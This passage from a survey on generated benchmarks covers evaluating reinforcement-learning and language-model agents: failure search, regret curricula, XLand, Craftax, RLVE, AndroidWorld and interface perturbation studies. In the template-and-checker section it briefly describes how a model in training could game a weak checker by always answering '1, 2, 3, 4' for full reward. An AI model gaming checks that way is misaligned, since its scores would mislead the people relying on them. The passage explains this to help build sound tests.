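Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, proposed searching for failures instead of waiting for them. The difficulty is that a good agent fails so rarely that there is almost no data from which to learn where it fails. They got around this by using weaker versions of the same agent, saved earlier in training:

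1. Record the starting conditions and outcomes of episodes played by the weaker versions, which fail much more often.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.
3. Draw many possible starting conditions from the generator and use the network to rank them.
4. Run the finished agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk.

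This finds failures but exaggerates how common they are, since it tests the agent mostly in dangerous conditions. To estimate the true failure rate, the evaluator draws conditions from a known distribution q that favours risky ones, and then corrects for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mu(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\, F(\theta_i)$$

Here μ is the generator's own distribution, and F is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not. Suppose severe conditions occur in 1% of the generator's environments but in half of the test environments, and the agent fails in all of these and no others. If 50 of 100 test environments are severe, the agent fails 50 times. Each failure has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100 = 0.01, which is the true failure rate under μ.

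In simulated driving and control of a humanoid robot, Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Their approach assumes that the finished agent fails in some of the same situations as the weaker ones. If the agent developed a new fault late in training, the network will direct the search elsewhere. The estimate stays correct on average as long as the sampling distribution q gives every failure some chance of being drawn. If that chance is tiny, though, the search can miss the failure as random testing would.

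### Unsolvable environments and regret

A search for failures has to be limited to reasonable environments, or its results may be useless. For example, an adversary that tries to minimise the agent's return and can place walls anywhere in a maze can simply seal off the goal, where any agent would fail. Unsolvable mazes can be removed by hand when there is a simple check for them, but in a physics simulation it may be hard to tell whether a robot could cross a given piece of ground.

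Regret deals with this by comparing the agent's return with the best return available in the same environment. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all the policies under consideration. Three invented mazes show the difference:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
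| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route with a dead end | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks the sealed maze, which is impossible to solve, but if it maximises regret instead, it picks the maze with the dead end because the agent could learn to solve it.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) turned this into a training method called PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, PAIRED uses a second agent as a substitute. One round works as follows:

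1. A neural network, the adversary, builds an environment by choosing its parameters, such as the positions of the walls.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play several episodes in it.
3. The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The protagonist learns to increase its own return. The adversary and the antagonist both learn to increase the difference.

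The adversary gets no reward from a sealed maze, where both agents score zero, or from a trivial one, where both succeed. It does best with environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. Once the protagonist learns to solve them, the adversary has to find others, so the environments tend to get harder as training goes on. If all three networks reached an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy would have the smallest possible worst-case regret, but training isn't guaranteed to get there.

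Later methods dropped the trained adversary or combined it with other ways of choosing levels. Prioritized Level Replay, one of the methods in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, generates levels at random, scores each one by how much the agent still seems able to learn from it, and replays the high-scoring ones more often. On Procgen's easy mode, it significantly reduced the generalisation gap in seven of the 16 games, and in ten when combined with a method that alters the training images. Its successor ACCEL also makes small edits to the levels it replays and keeps the edited levels that score highly. It can therefore start from nearly empty mazes and build complicated ones without a network that designs them.

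### Problems with estimating regret

All these methods depend on an estimate of regret, which can be inaccurate. In PAIRED, the antagonist is still learning, so if neither agent can solve a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building similar ones. The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two agents. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* found that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. A version that also replayed earlier high-regret tracks produced more complex tracks.

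Replay methods usually have no second agent, so they compare the agent with its own expectations. A common score, which *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* also uses, is the positive value loss. For each step t of an episode, it adds up the agent's surprises from that step onwards:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here δ_t measures how much better step t went than the agent's value network predicted, based on the reward and the network's next prediction. The factor γλ is below 1, so later values of δ count for less. The score is the average of A_t over the episode, with negative values counted as zero. A high score therefore means the agent recently did better than its value network predicted.

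This score can differ from regret. If an agent always fails in a solvable maze and its value network has learned to predict failure, the score is zero even though the agent's regret is as large as it can be. The score may also be high in a maze that the agent has already mastered, where its regret is zero, if the value network's predictions are still inaccurate.

In experiments by Rutherford and colleagues, the usual scores tracked how often the agent succeeded in a level rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. Their own method chooses levels that the agent solves some of the time, without using regret. But like the positive value loss, it passes over a solvable level that the agent has never solved, so it is a better guide to what an agent can learn next than to where it will fail.

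A search for high regret may keep returning to environments where the agent cannot improve, even if regret is measured perfectly. In Biedenkapp's ten-step game, for example, an agent that has to discover the hidden context scores on average at least half a point less than one that knows it, and further training cannot remove that gap.

These errors matter more in training, where a method has to score thousands of levels with little computation, than in testing, where an evaluator can examine each failure the search finds. In a maze, the evaluator can use a shortest-path program to confirm that the goal was reachable. In a task with complicated physics, the evaluator can train a new agent on the failed environment alone. If the new agent succeeds, the environment was solvable and the original policy was at fault. If it also fails, the evaluator still doesn't know whether any policy could have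 succeeded. Benjamins and colleagues, who trained such specialists for their CartPole comparison, warn that a specialist may fall short of the best possible return.

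## How have later simulated benchmarks used generators?

Most of the generators described so far change a pole's length, a background or the layout of a level, but not the task itself, such as balancing the pole or reaching the coin. Later benchmarks also generate goals, rules, opponents and, most recently, the code of whole games.

### Towers and dungeons

In Obstacle Tower, which Juliani and colleagues released in 2019, the agent climbs a three-dimensional tower whose generated floors get harder towards the top. A researcher can keep one visual theme out of training to test whether the agent copes with unfamiliar surroundings.

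A year later, Küttler and colleagues turned the dungeon game NetHack into the NetHack Learning Environment. The player descends through about fifty generated floors to retrieve an amulet, and people typically need years of practice to win. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues noted in *Craftax* (2024) that no hand-written or trained program had completed the game. NetHack demands so many skills at once that researchers cannot tell from a low score which one is missing. MiniHack (2021) uses NetHack's rules to build small levels, so researchers can test one skill at a time.

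### XLand

DeepMind's XLand made the goal a parameter too. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define each task by three parts that a researcher can vary separately:

- **The world:** the terrain, the objects, and where everything starts.
- **The game:** one goal for each player. A goal combines simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid", using "and", "or" and "not".
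- **The co-players:** the policies that control the other one or two players.

A player earns a point for every time step on which its goal is met, up to 900 per episode. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. The agent sees its own goal but not the other players' goals. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 basic relations are enough for more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

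The main test has 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different sets of co-players, making 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues balanced the games so that competitive and cooperative ones, and simple and complicated ones, were all well represented. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them out of training.

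The maximum return varies widely between games and is usually unknown. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided an agent's score in each game by the best score a mixture of known agents could get. They reported percentiles of these ratios, from the lowest up to the median. A 10th percentile of 0.8 means the agent reached at least 80% of the reference score in about nine games out of ten. They stopped at the median so that an agent could not make up for failing half the games by excelling at the rest.

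The final agent's 10th-percentile score was 82% of the reference, and its median was 112%. The reference came from earlier agents, so the median shows that it beat them, not that it played perfectly. It earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5% and concluded that even a human couldn't have solved them, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand somewhere. With these tasks included, every agent's worst-case score would have been zero. On the 42 hand-written tasks, the agent averaged 585 points out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible return.

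Training the agent on uniformly drawn tasks worked poorly because most were too easy or too hard. The training process kept a task only if the agent usually did better than random play but rarely scored highly. In an experiment with a shorter training run, removing this filter reduced performance by about 65%.

The generator always connected upper floors with ramps, but in one hand-made world the agent had to reach an upper floor without one. In one episode, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a general habit of throwing things about when stuck, and a single episode can't show how often this behaviour succeeds.

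### XLand-MiniGrid

Few other researchers could build on these results, because DeepMind had not released XLand and training was expensive. A later XLand agent took five weeks to train. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative set on a flat grid. It has no opponents, but its rules can be changed.

In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns both into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it loses an object it needs and can no longer succeed in that attempt. The agent isn't shown the rules or the goal. It attempts the same task repeatedly, with the objects in new positions each time, and has to remember what it has found out.

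The generator works backwards from a goal. It picks a rule that produces each object the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on. It places only the starting objects on the grid, then adds useless objects and rules that lead to dead ends, so that trying everything is a bad strategy. Nikulin and colleagues provide four collections of at least a million tasks each. The simplest has no chains of rules, while tasks in the hardest have up to 18 rules. Researchers can also change the generator's settings to make their own collections.

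Nikulin and colleagues gave agents 25 attempts at each of 4,096 tasks. They recommended comparing methods by the 20th-percentile score because easy tasks dominate the mean. Their agent used RL², which carries memory from one episode to the next. Its performance was far from optimal, even after a trillion training steps on one of the hardest task collections.

They also removed some types of goal from training and tested agents on 4,096 tasks with those goals. A large gap remained even in the simplest collection. This test requires extrapolation along a parameter with no natural order, which Kirk and colleagues ranked as the hardest kind. It is even harder here because the agent must discover by trial and error that an unfamiliar kind of goal exists.

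### Graphics processors and the cost of a test

XLand-MiniGrid and Craftax both use JAX, a library that compiles Python programs to run on graphics processors. Usually, the environment runs on an ordinary processor and the neural network on a graphics processor, so data has to move between them at every step. With JAX, both can run on the graphics processor, which can run thousands of copies of the environment at once. Matthews and colleagues used this approach to make their version of the survival game Crafter about 250 times faster than the original.

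In XLand-MiniGrid, the default limit on a 13×13 grid is 3 × 13 × 13 = 507 steps per attempt, so 25 attempts at each of 4,096 tasks take up to 52 million steps. That would take nearly three hours at 5,000 steps per second, but under a minute at a million steps per second, roughly the speed Nikulin and colleagues measured for training on one graphics processor with a smaller grid. At the higher speed, it is practical to test every saved version of a policy on thousands of tasks.

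When training takes less compute, researchers can also repeat whole training runs, which extra test episodes cannot replace. Matthews and colleagues trained each of their main Craftax agents ten times, for a billion steps each time. One such run can finish in an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

The speed restricts what a generator can do. Nikulin and colleagues could not run their backwards task generator efficiently in JAX, so they made the tasks in advance and stored them. Larger grids and more rules also slow the simulation, partly because graphics processors are badly suited to programs with many branching decisions.

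### Craftax

Crafter, the game that Matthews and colleagues rewrote, is a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent explores a generated landscape, finds food, fights monsters and makes tools, earning one point for each of 22 achievements. Their faster version, Craftax-Classic, keeps these rules. Ordinary PPO reached about 90% of the maximum return on Craftax-Classic in 51 minutes, so they considered it solved and built Craftax, a harder game with ideas from NetHack.

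Craftax has nine generated floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements, and harder achievements earn more reward. Some of the rules also change. The game shuffles the effects of the coloured potions in every episode, so an agent has to try them out and remember the results. The program exposes the full world state, so a researcher can edit individual levels as well as choose seeds. There are two standard tests, one allowing a billion training steps and the other a million.

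After a billion steps, agents had mastered most of the basic achievements, and those with a memory had made some progress on the intermediate ones, but none had made progress on the harder ones. Three methods that reward agents for exploring did not help, and ten times as much training helped only slightly. *The Craftax Benchmark*, the project's website, reports that agents completed no achievements in the two hardest classes. The full game was still difficult in 2026, when *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) tested several algorithms on separate Craftax goals and found that many were never achieved.

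Results on Craftax-Classic are much better. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained an agent partly inside a learned model of the game. The agent earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after only a million steps in the real game. The paper reports 53.2% for DreamerV3, an earlier method of the same kind, and 65.0% for human players.

An agent can score high on average and still have a specific weakness. For example, an agent that gets 20 of the 22 achievements in every episode but never the other two scores 91%. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained PPO for 10 billion steps and then recorded 10,000 new episodes. The agent got almost every achievement in each episode but found a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the margin of error is about one percentage point, but the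 figure describes a single trained agent.

Matthews and colleagues also used Craftax to compare methods that choose training levels. Only Prioritized Level Replay did significantly better than training on random levels. One version of ACCEL, which edits levels by swapping tiles, produced agents that collected diamonds in over 30% of episodes on the edited levels but only 7% on normal ones. The edits had probably made the levels easier, for instance by moving resources closer to the start. The comparison tested every method on the same 20 levels. Its error bars show variation across ten training runs but not the variation due to which test levels were drawn, even though adding more levels would have taken very little extra compute.

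### Kinetix

Several members of the Craftax team later built *Kinetix* (2024), which takes nearly the opposite approach to XLand. The goal is always for a green shape to touch a blue one without touching a red one, while the generator varies the physical objects. It assembles two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, so a level may amount to a walking robot, a gripper or a simple video game. Researchers can generate levels at random, edit them or draw them by hand.

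The team trained one agent on tens of millions of generated levels, which was practical because they used a fast physics engine that runs on graphics processors. They chose training levels with the method of Rutherford and colleagues, which favours levels the agent solves only some of the time. They then tested the agent on levels designed by people. It solved some of these without further training, and a little extra training on a chosen level worked much better than training from scratch. The agent also solved some levels on which training from scratch failed completely.

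Every level has the same goal, so these results show how well an agent can control unfamiliar machines but not how well it can handle unfamiliar goals, which XLand and XLand-MiniGrid do test.

### Buildings, roads and robot arms

Designers can vary games however they like, but it is often unclear what real-world variation those changes represent. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that stays within realistic limits to generate 6,000 simulated buildings. For commercial buildings, the program varies the size, windows, insulation and air leakage within ranges based on building standards for each climate. The agent controls the heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and loses points when rooms are too warm or too cold. It can also lose points for using energy.

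There are six types of building, with 1,000 examples of each, split into training and test sets. The benchmark separates four kinds of change:

| What changes for the test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Keep rooms at 21 °C only when someone is there, instead of all the time |
| Dynamics | Control a house with different insulation |
| Controls | Set the temperature of the supplied air as well as its flow |
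| Type of building | Move from a shop to a small office |

To test the effect of changes in dynamics, Taboga and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each of 100 test houses. They compared the specialists with two kinds of general policy trained on other houses, one of which also received five facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The specialists did best, followed by the policy with the extra facts. All three usually kept the temperature near the target, but the general policies failed badly in a few houses.

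The gap probably overstates how hard it is to generalise between houses. Every policy trained for 4 million steps, and a specialist did all of its training in its own test house. An episode lasts 25,920 steps, so a general policy could start episodes in only about 160 of the 900 training houses. More training might have reduced the number of bad failures.

Taboga and colleagues also divide each return by that of a conventional controller. Returns are penalties, so a ratio below 1 is better than the conventional controller. For specialists trained on eight of the houses to hold a constant temperature, the median ratio was 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other, so how well the same training method compares depends heavily on the season. The researchers tuned the conventional controller on the test buildings, which gave it an advantage.

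In a further experiment, one policy learned to control four types of building. It beat the conventional controller in some of 20 new buildings, all of types it had trained on. The simulator is fast even on ordinary processors. Going by the step times that Taboga and colleagues report, simulating 90 days takes about half a second for a house and 11 seconds for a medium-sized office.

MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds roads from standard pieces such as curves, junctions and roundabouts, and then adds traffic. Researchers can choose the pieces and the amount of traffic, or import recorded scenes from real roads. Agents trained on a larger and more varied set of scenes did better on new scenes, both generated and recorded. This matches the results from Procgen, but the recorded scenes also let researchers check the generator.

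*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) adds variation to an existing fixed suite, LIBERO, instead of generating tasks from scratch. In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm carries out written instructions, such as putting an object in a drawer. Most policies tested on it learn from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the method of testing applies to both. *LIBERO-Plus* varies seven things: object arrangement, camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise.

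Changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting position reduced success the most, and even modest ones could lower it from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but further tests indicated that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A policy that has memorised what to do in each familiar scene will pass any test that only rephrases the request, so the evaluator has to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task to detect the memorisation.

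### Games written by a language model

People programmed all of these generators by hand. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write each environment from a short description. The model produces a game as a single JavaScript file, which people can play in a browser and agents can train on. Truong and colleagues made imitations of eight Atari games and all 16 Procgen games. Fourteen of the Procgen imitations ran faster than the originals on a single processor core.

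They trained agents with PPO and IMPALA (here a training algorithm, not the network in the CoinRun experiments) for 100 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, then tested them on eight held-out seeds per game. The table gives average returns for some of the Procgen imitations.

| Game | Random play | IMPALA | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starpilot | 1.8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Bigfish | 0.6 | 18.5 | 31.4 |
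| CoinRun | 4.8 | 108.1 | 11.8 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Jumper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

These returns are not comparable with those from the original games, which score points differently. In Maze, both algorithms did worse than random play. The agents always took their most likely action during testing, and Keshari found that this rule could make a trained agent score worse than random play in the original Miner and Heist. Eight seeds are also very few for a benchmark that can make new levels with almost no effort.

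New versions of a game are also cheap. The four that Truong and colleagues describe each cost 7 to 36 cents and took the language model 2 to 11 minutes. One version of Breakout has smaller bricks and three balls, and no longer replaces a lost ball. Another version moves the Arctic game Frostbite to a jungle.

The Breakout version changes several things at once, so an agent's failure could not be traced to any one of them. The jungle version is meant to change only the appearance, like the visual tests in KAGE-Bench, but about 300 lines of its code differ from the original. PlayTrain automatically checks that a game runs, produces the same images for the same seed and actions, and calculates rewards correctly. It does not compare a new version's rules with the original's or check that its levels are solvable. Truong and colleagues trained new agents on each version and did not test how well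 agents trained on the original performed on the new versions.

Controlled variation is still possible, but the researcher has to request and verify it. The researcher can prompt the language model to expose a number, such as gravity or the count of balls, and then vary it in an ordinary sweep. For a purely visual change, the researcher can run both versions with the same seeds and actions and check that the underlying game states match at every step, as they should. Truong and colleagues used this kind of check on a JavaScript copy of Craftax-Classic, running it side by side with an existing version.

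Language models can also write training environments for an existing benchmark. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use one to write new variations of the Craftax world, to help an agent progress from what it can already do to what the full game requires. If the test still uses Craftax's own generator, mistakes in the generated code may waste training time but cannot change what the test measures.

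## Can generators test language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text or screenshots and chooses actions, such as tapping a button or calling another program. Much of the work on reinforcement-learning environments has moved from simulated physics to these agents, as *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes. Generators have become popular again for testing and training them.

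The main problem with fixed test questions is contamination. Language models learn from internet text, which can include published test questions and their answers, so a correct answer may come from memory. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that an agent with internet access may find a public solution during the test. A generator can make new questions after a model has finished training.

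Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a large supply of problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times and earns reward for correct answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) note in *RLVE* that progress levels off on a finite set of problems. The model also learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so a set that suits it early in training will not suit it later.

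### Templates and checkers

Zeng and colleagues build each generator from a text template, a program that draws the parameters, and a program that checks the answer. A difficulty level d controls which parameters are likely. Here is a version of their sorting task, with invented numbers:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Template | "Sort the N numbers in ascending order", followed by the list |
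| Difficulty | N = d + 3, so d = 1 gives four numbers |
| Parameters drawn from a seed | 42, 7, 88, 19 |
| Checker | Sorts the list itself and gives reward 1 for "7, 19, 42, 88", otherwise 0 |

Putting the four numbers in a random order would succeed one time in 24, and with six numbers, at d = 3, one time in 720. The checker has to be designed as carefully as the problems. If it tested only whether the numbers were in ascending order, "1, 2, 3, 4" would earn full reward on every list of four, and a model in training could learn to give that answer.

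Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A Sudoku generator, for example, fills in a complete grid and hides some cells, which guarantees that the puzzle has a solution. The checker only has to test the rows, columns and boxes of the agent's answer, and it accepts any valid solution if there are several.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. Some parameters change a problem's difficulty, some change its structure, and others change only its style, such as the names of variables. Moving from easy to hard settings lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 71.9 percentage points on code tasks and 33.8 on graph tasks, and that of DeepSeek-R1 by 61.8 and 29.6 points.

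Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the models may be applying memorised solution templates. The drops alone are weak evidence for this, since harder problems should lower anyone's score. A large drop after a change of style would be stronger evidence. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are of little use for judging current ones.

### Training on hundreds of generators

RLVE has 400 hand-written generators and adjusts the difficulty of each one separately. Each generator starts at level 0, and its top level rises by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level. This rule is similar to the one that helped agents learn Frogs. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty range fixed, a narrow range stopped being useful once the model had mastered it, and with a wide range most of the training went to unsuitable problems.

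They also set aside 50 generators and drew 50 test problems from each. They then trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models scored better on the 50 unseen generators when they had trained on more generators. Even one generator can produce unlimited problems, so the gain came from having more kinds of task. The robot-navigation study by Jestel and colleagues did not include a test like this.

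The benefits partly carry over to problems that people wrote. Training on all 400 generators raised a small model's average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. Results from Reasoning Gym varied more. Training on its mathematics generators improved one small model by 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but another by only 1.1. On the easier GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error.

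### Phone tasks with random details

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to real software, using 116 task templates for 20 Android apps. One template asks the agent to text a certain message to a certain phone number. A seed determines the message and the number, and a program later checks the phone's message database to see whether the agent sent the text. Every task starts on the same simulated phone, with the clock reset to the same minute.

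Their best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. With three other draws of the details, it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. A success rate of 29% on 116 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so this spread does not show that the details matter.

In a second, more informative experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of several tasks, first with the same details every time and then with new ones. The agent always failed the tasks that involved adding or editing something when the details were fixed, but it solved some of them fairly often when the details changed. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and editing a note. A test with only the original details would have suggested that the agent could do neither. The 2024 scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use.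 *MAPLE* (2026), for example, calls it the standard proving ground for phone agents.

AndroidWorld varies the details of a task but not the appearance of the apps. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces DigiWorld, a set of 15 purpose-built phone apps. DigiWorld varies the task details, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen, giving more than 3.2 million combinations in total. Before any test, programs remove combinations that make no sense, that make the task impossible (such as a payment larger than the account balance) or in which the task is already complete at the start.

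To show why this variation matters, D'Oro and colleagues recorded the taps and keystrokes from a leading model's successful attempts, then replayed them with a small script that took no input from the screen.

| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (fixed desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (fixed phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (varied phone tasks) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

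The script can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success to record in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, this is 97%. Brute, the program that memorised button presses, exploited the same weakness in Atari games.

D'Oro and colleagues also changed one factor at a time. Changing the task details shifted Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by an average of 19 percentage points, changing the stored data by 17, the theme by 16 and the starting screen by 14. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so chance differences between attempts inflate all four. The theme's true effect may therefore be smaller than 16 points.

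### Generated research tasks

Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, which generates machine-learning research problems in which an agent writes part of a learning program. In one task, the agent writes the loss function and the network for a reinforcement-learning method, and can try them out on a simulated robot called Ant and the Atari game Freeway. The evaluator then uses the agent's code to train new policies on two environments that the agent was not told about, one of which is Craftax. Like the 2008 competition, this tests a learning method, but here the agent has written part of the method.

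A task domain with m program parts, d datasets and b versions of its code usually gives

$$N = 6b\,(2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

tasks. Each part is either open to the agent or fixed, with at least one open. Each dataset goes to practice, to the hidden test or to neither, with at least one in each of the first two groups. The 6 comes from three possible objectives and two starting points for the code. Image classification has m = 4, d = 9 and b = 1, which gives 6 × 15 × 18,660 = 1,679,400 tasks.

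The 14 domains contain about 99 billion tasks in total, but about 97 billion of these come from one domain, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median domain has around 60,000. Many tasks also differ only in which datasets they use, so the total is a poor measure of their variety. Goldie and colleagues recommend sampling a domain first, then a task within it, so that the largest domain doesn't dominate.

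Three open-weight models were tested on DiscoBench, a fixed selection of these tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part and 40.5% when it had to write every part. Some code failed because it overfitted, assuming that the data would have the same dimensions as the practice datasets. No model did as well overall as the standard algorithms in head-to-head comparisons.

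In another experiment, a second language model rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 generated tasks. With more tasks, the agent's rating on hidden datasets rose steadily, from 965 to 1,067 in the domains used for tuning and from 983 to 1,024 in other domains. The gain in other domains is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Ratings on the practice datasets showed no such trend, so a test without hidden datasets would not have shown the benefit.

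### The same task with a different interface

A language-model agent usually reads a list of available actions or tools, with a name and a description for each. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments without changing their effects or the tasks. Any drop in performance must therefore come from how the model responds to the new names, by the same argument that Cherepanov and colleagues make about visual changes.

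In the simulated shop WebShop, the score of AgentLM-14B, a model trained on recordings of successful sessions, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the actions were renamed with synonyms. Models without this training were mostly stable, and GPT-3.5 rose from 46.0 to 56.4. One exception was GPT-5-mini, which fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when the names were meaningless symbols.

Reinforcement learning can create a similar dependence. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to call tools. Training raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% on the original interface, but only from 33.9% to 40.6% under changes such as typos, lookalike tools and cheaper alternatives. Replacing the tool names with neutral labels raised accuracy under these changes to 49.5%, and training on varied interfaces with those labels raised it to 54.2%, so the labels alone account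 for about two-thirds of the improvement. Adding a penalty for treating equivalent tools differently gave 56.1%, but each method had only one training run, so a two-point difference could be chance. A newer model with 4 billion parameters lost far less accuracy under the changes to begin with.

Some failures are easy to repair. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found that adding similar-looking tools caused most of the drop in a small model's performance. On one benchmark, interface changes made the model fail 45 problems it had previously solved. All 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls, which ordinary software can detect. Reporting the errors to the model and asking for a correction recovered 33 of the 45.

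### Current models and altered tasks

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and legal work and gives partial credit, while Toolathlon has tasks across several applications and scores them as pass or fail. Xu and colleagues edited the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Each edit removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, so there were 12 kinds. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the edits.

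| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, edited | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

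Every model lost points on both benchmarks. Each original score is based on only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little. A Toolathlon score of 32, for example, has a standard error of about 9 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest original score of all, fell much too far on APEX-Agents for the small sample to explain. Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which this model solved the original task but failed the edited one. Its written reasoning did not suggest in any of them that someone might have altered the instructions, context or tools.

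Some of these edits change the task itself. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance by far the most. The agent then had to notice the gap and ask a simulated user for the missing detail, which the original task did not require. A lower score may therefore show that the agent is bad at asking questions, even if it can still do the original task well.

The study by Tajdini and colleagues has a similar problem. In one group of tests, the "correct" tool was a cheaper or faster one, but the request included no preference for either. An agent that chose the familiar tool had arguably done nothing wrong. Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality is a useful check. If the best behaviour changes, the agent must be able to find that out, and the evaluator should report the result separately from results for changes of name or style.

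### What counts as a training environment?

A pretrained language model has no known set of training environments comparable to Procgen's 200 training levels. Its training text may contain sorting exercises, guides to phone apps and discussions of the benchmark itself, so a newly generated task may be new only in its details. The evaluator therefore cannot calculate the usual generalisation gap.

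Researchers can still measure what a known stage of training has added. The renaming tests do this by comparing performance on the interface used in fine-tuning with performance on one that wasn't used. Zeng and colleagues likewise kept 50 generators out of the reinforcement-learning stage, though the models may have seen similar problems in earlier training.

DiscoGen hides the test datasets while the agent works, but the model may already have learned which methods suit a public environment such as Craftax. Goldie and colleagues argue their design reduces contamination but do not measure by how much. They plan a private version with datasets they have not named publicly, much like the secret tests of 2011.

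A public generator also allows environment overfitting. New names and phone numbers stop a model from reproducing a memorised answer to an AndroidWorld task, but a developer could still train it on thousands of examples from the same 116 templates.

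## What is gained and lost compared with a fixed benchmark suite?

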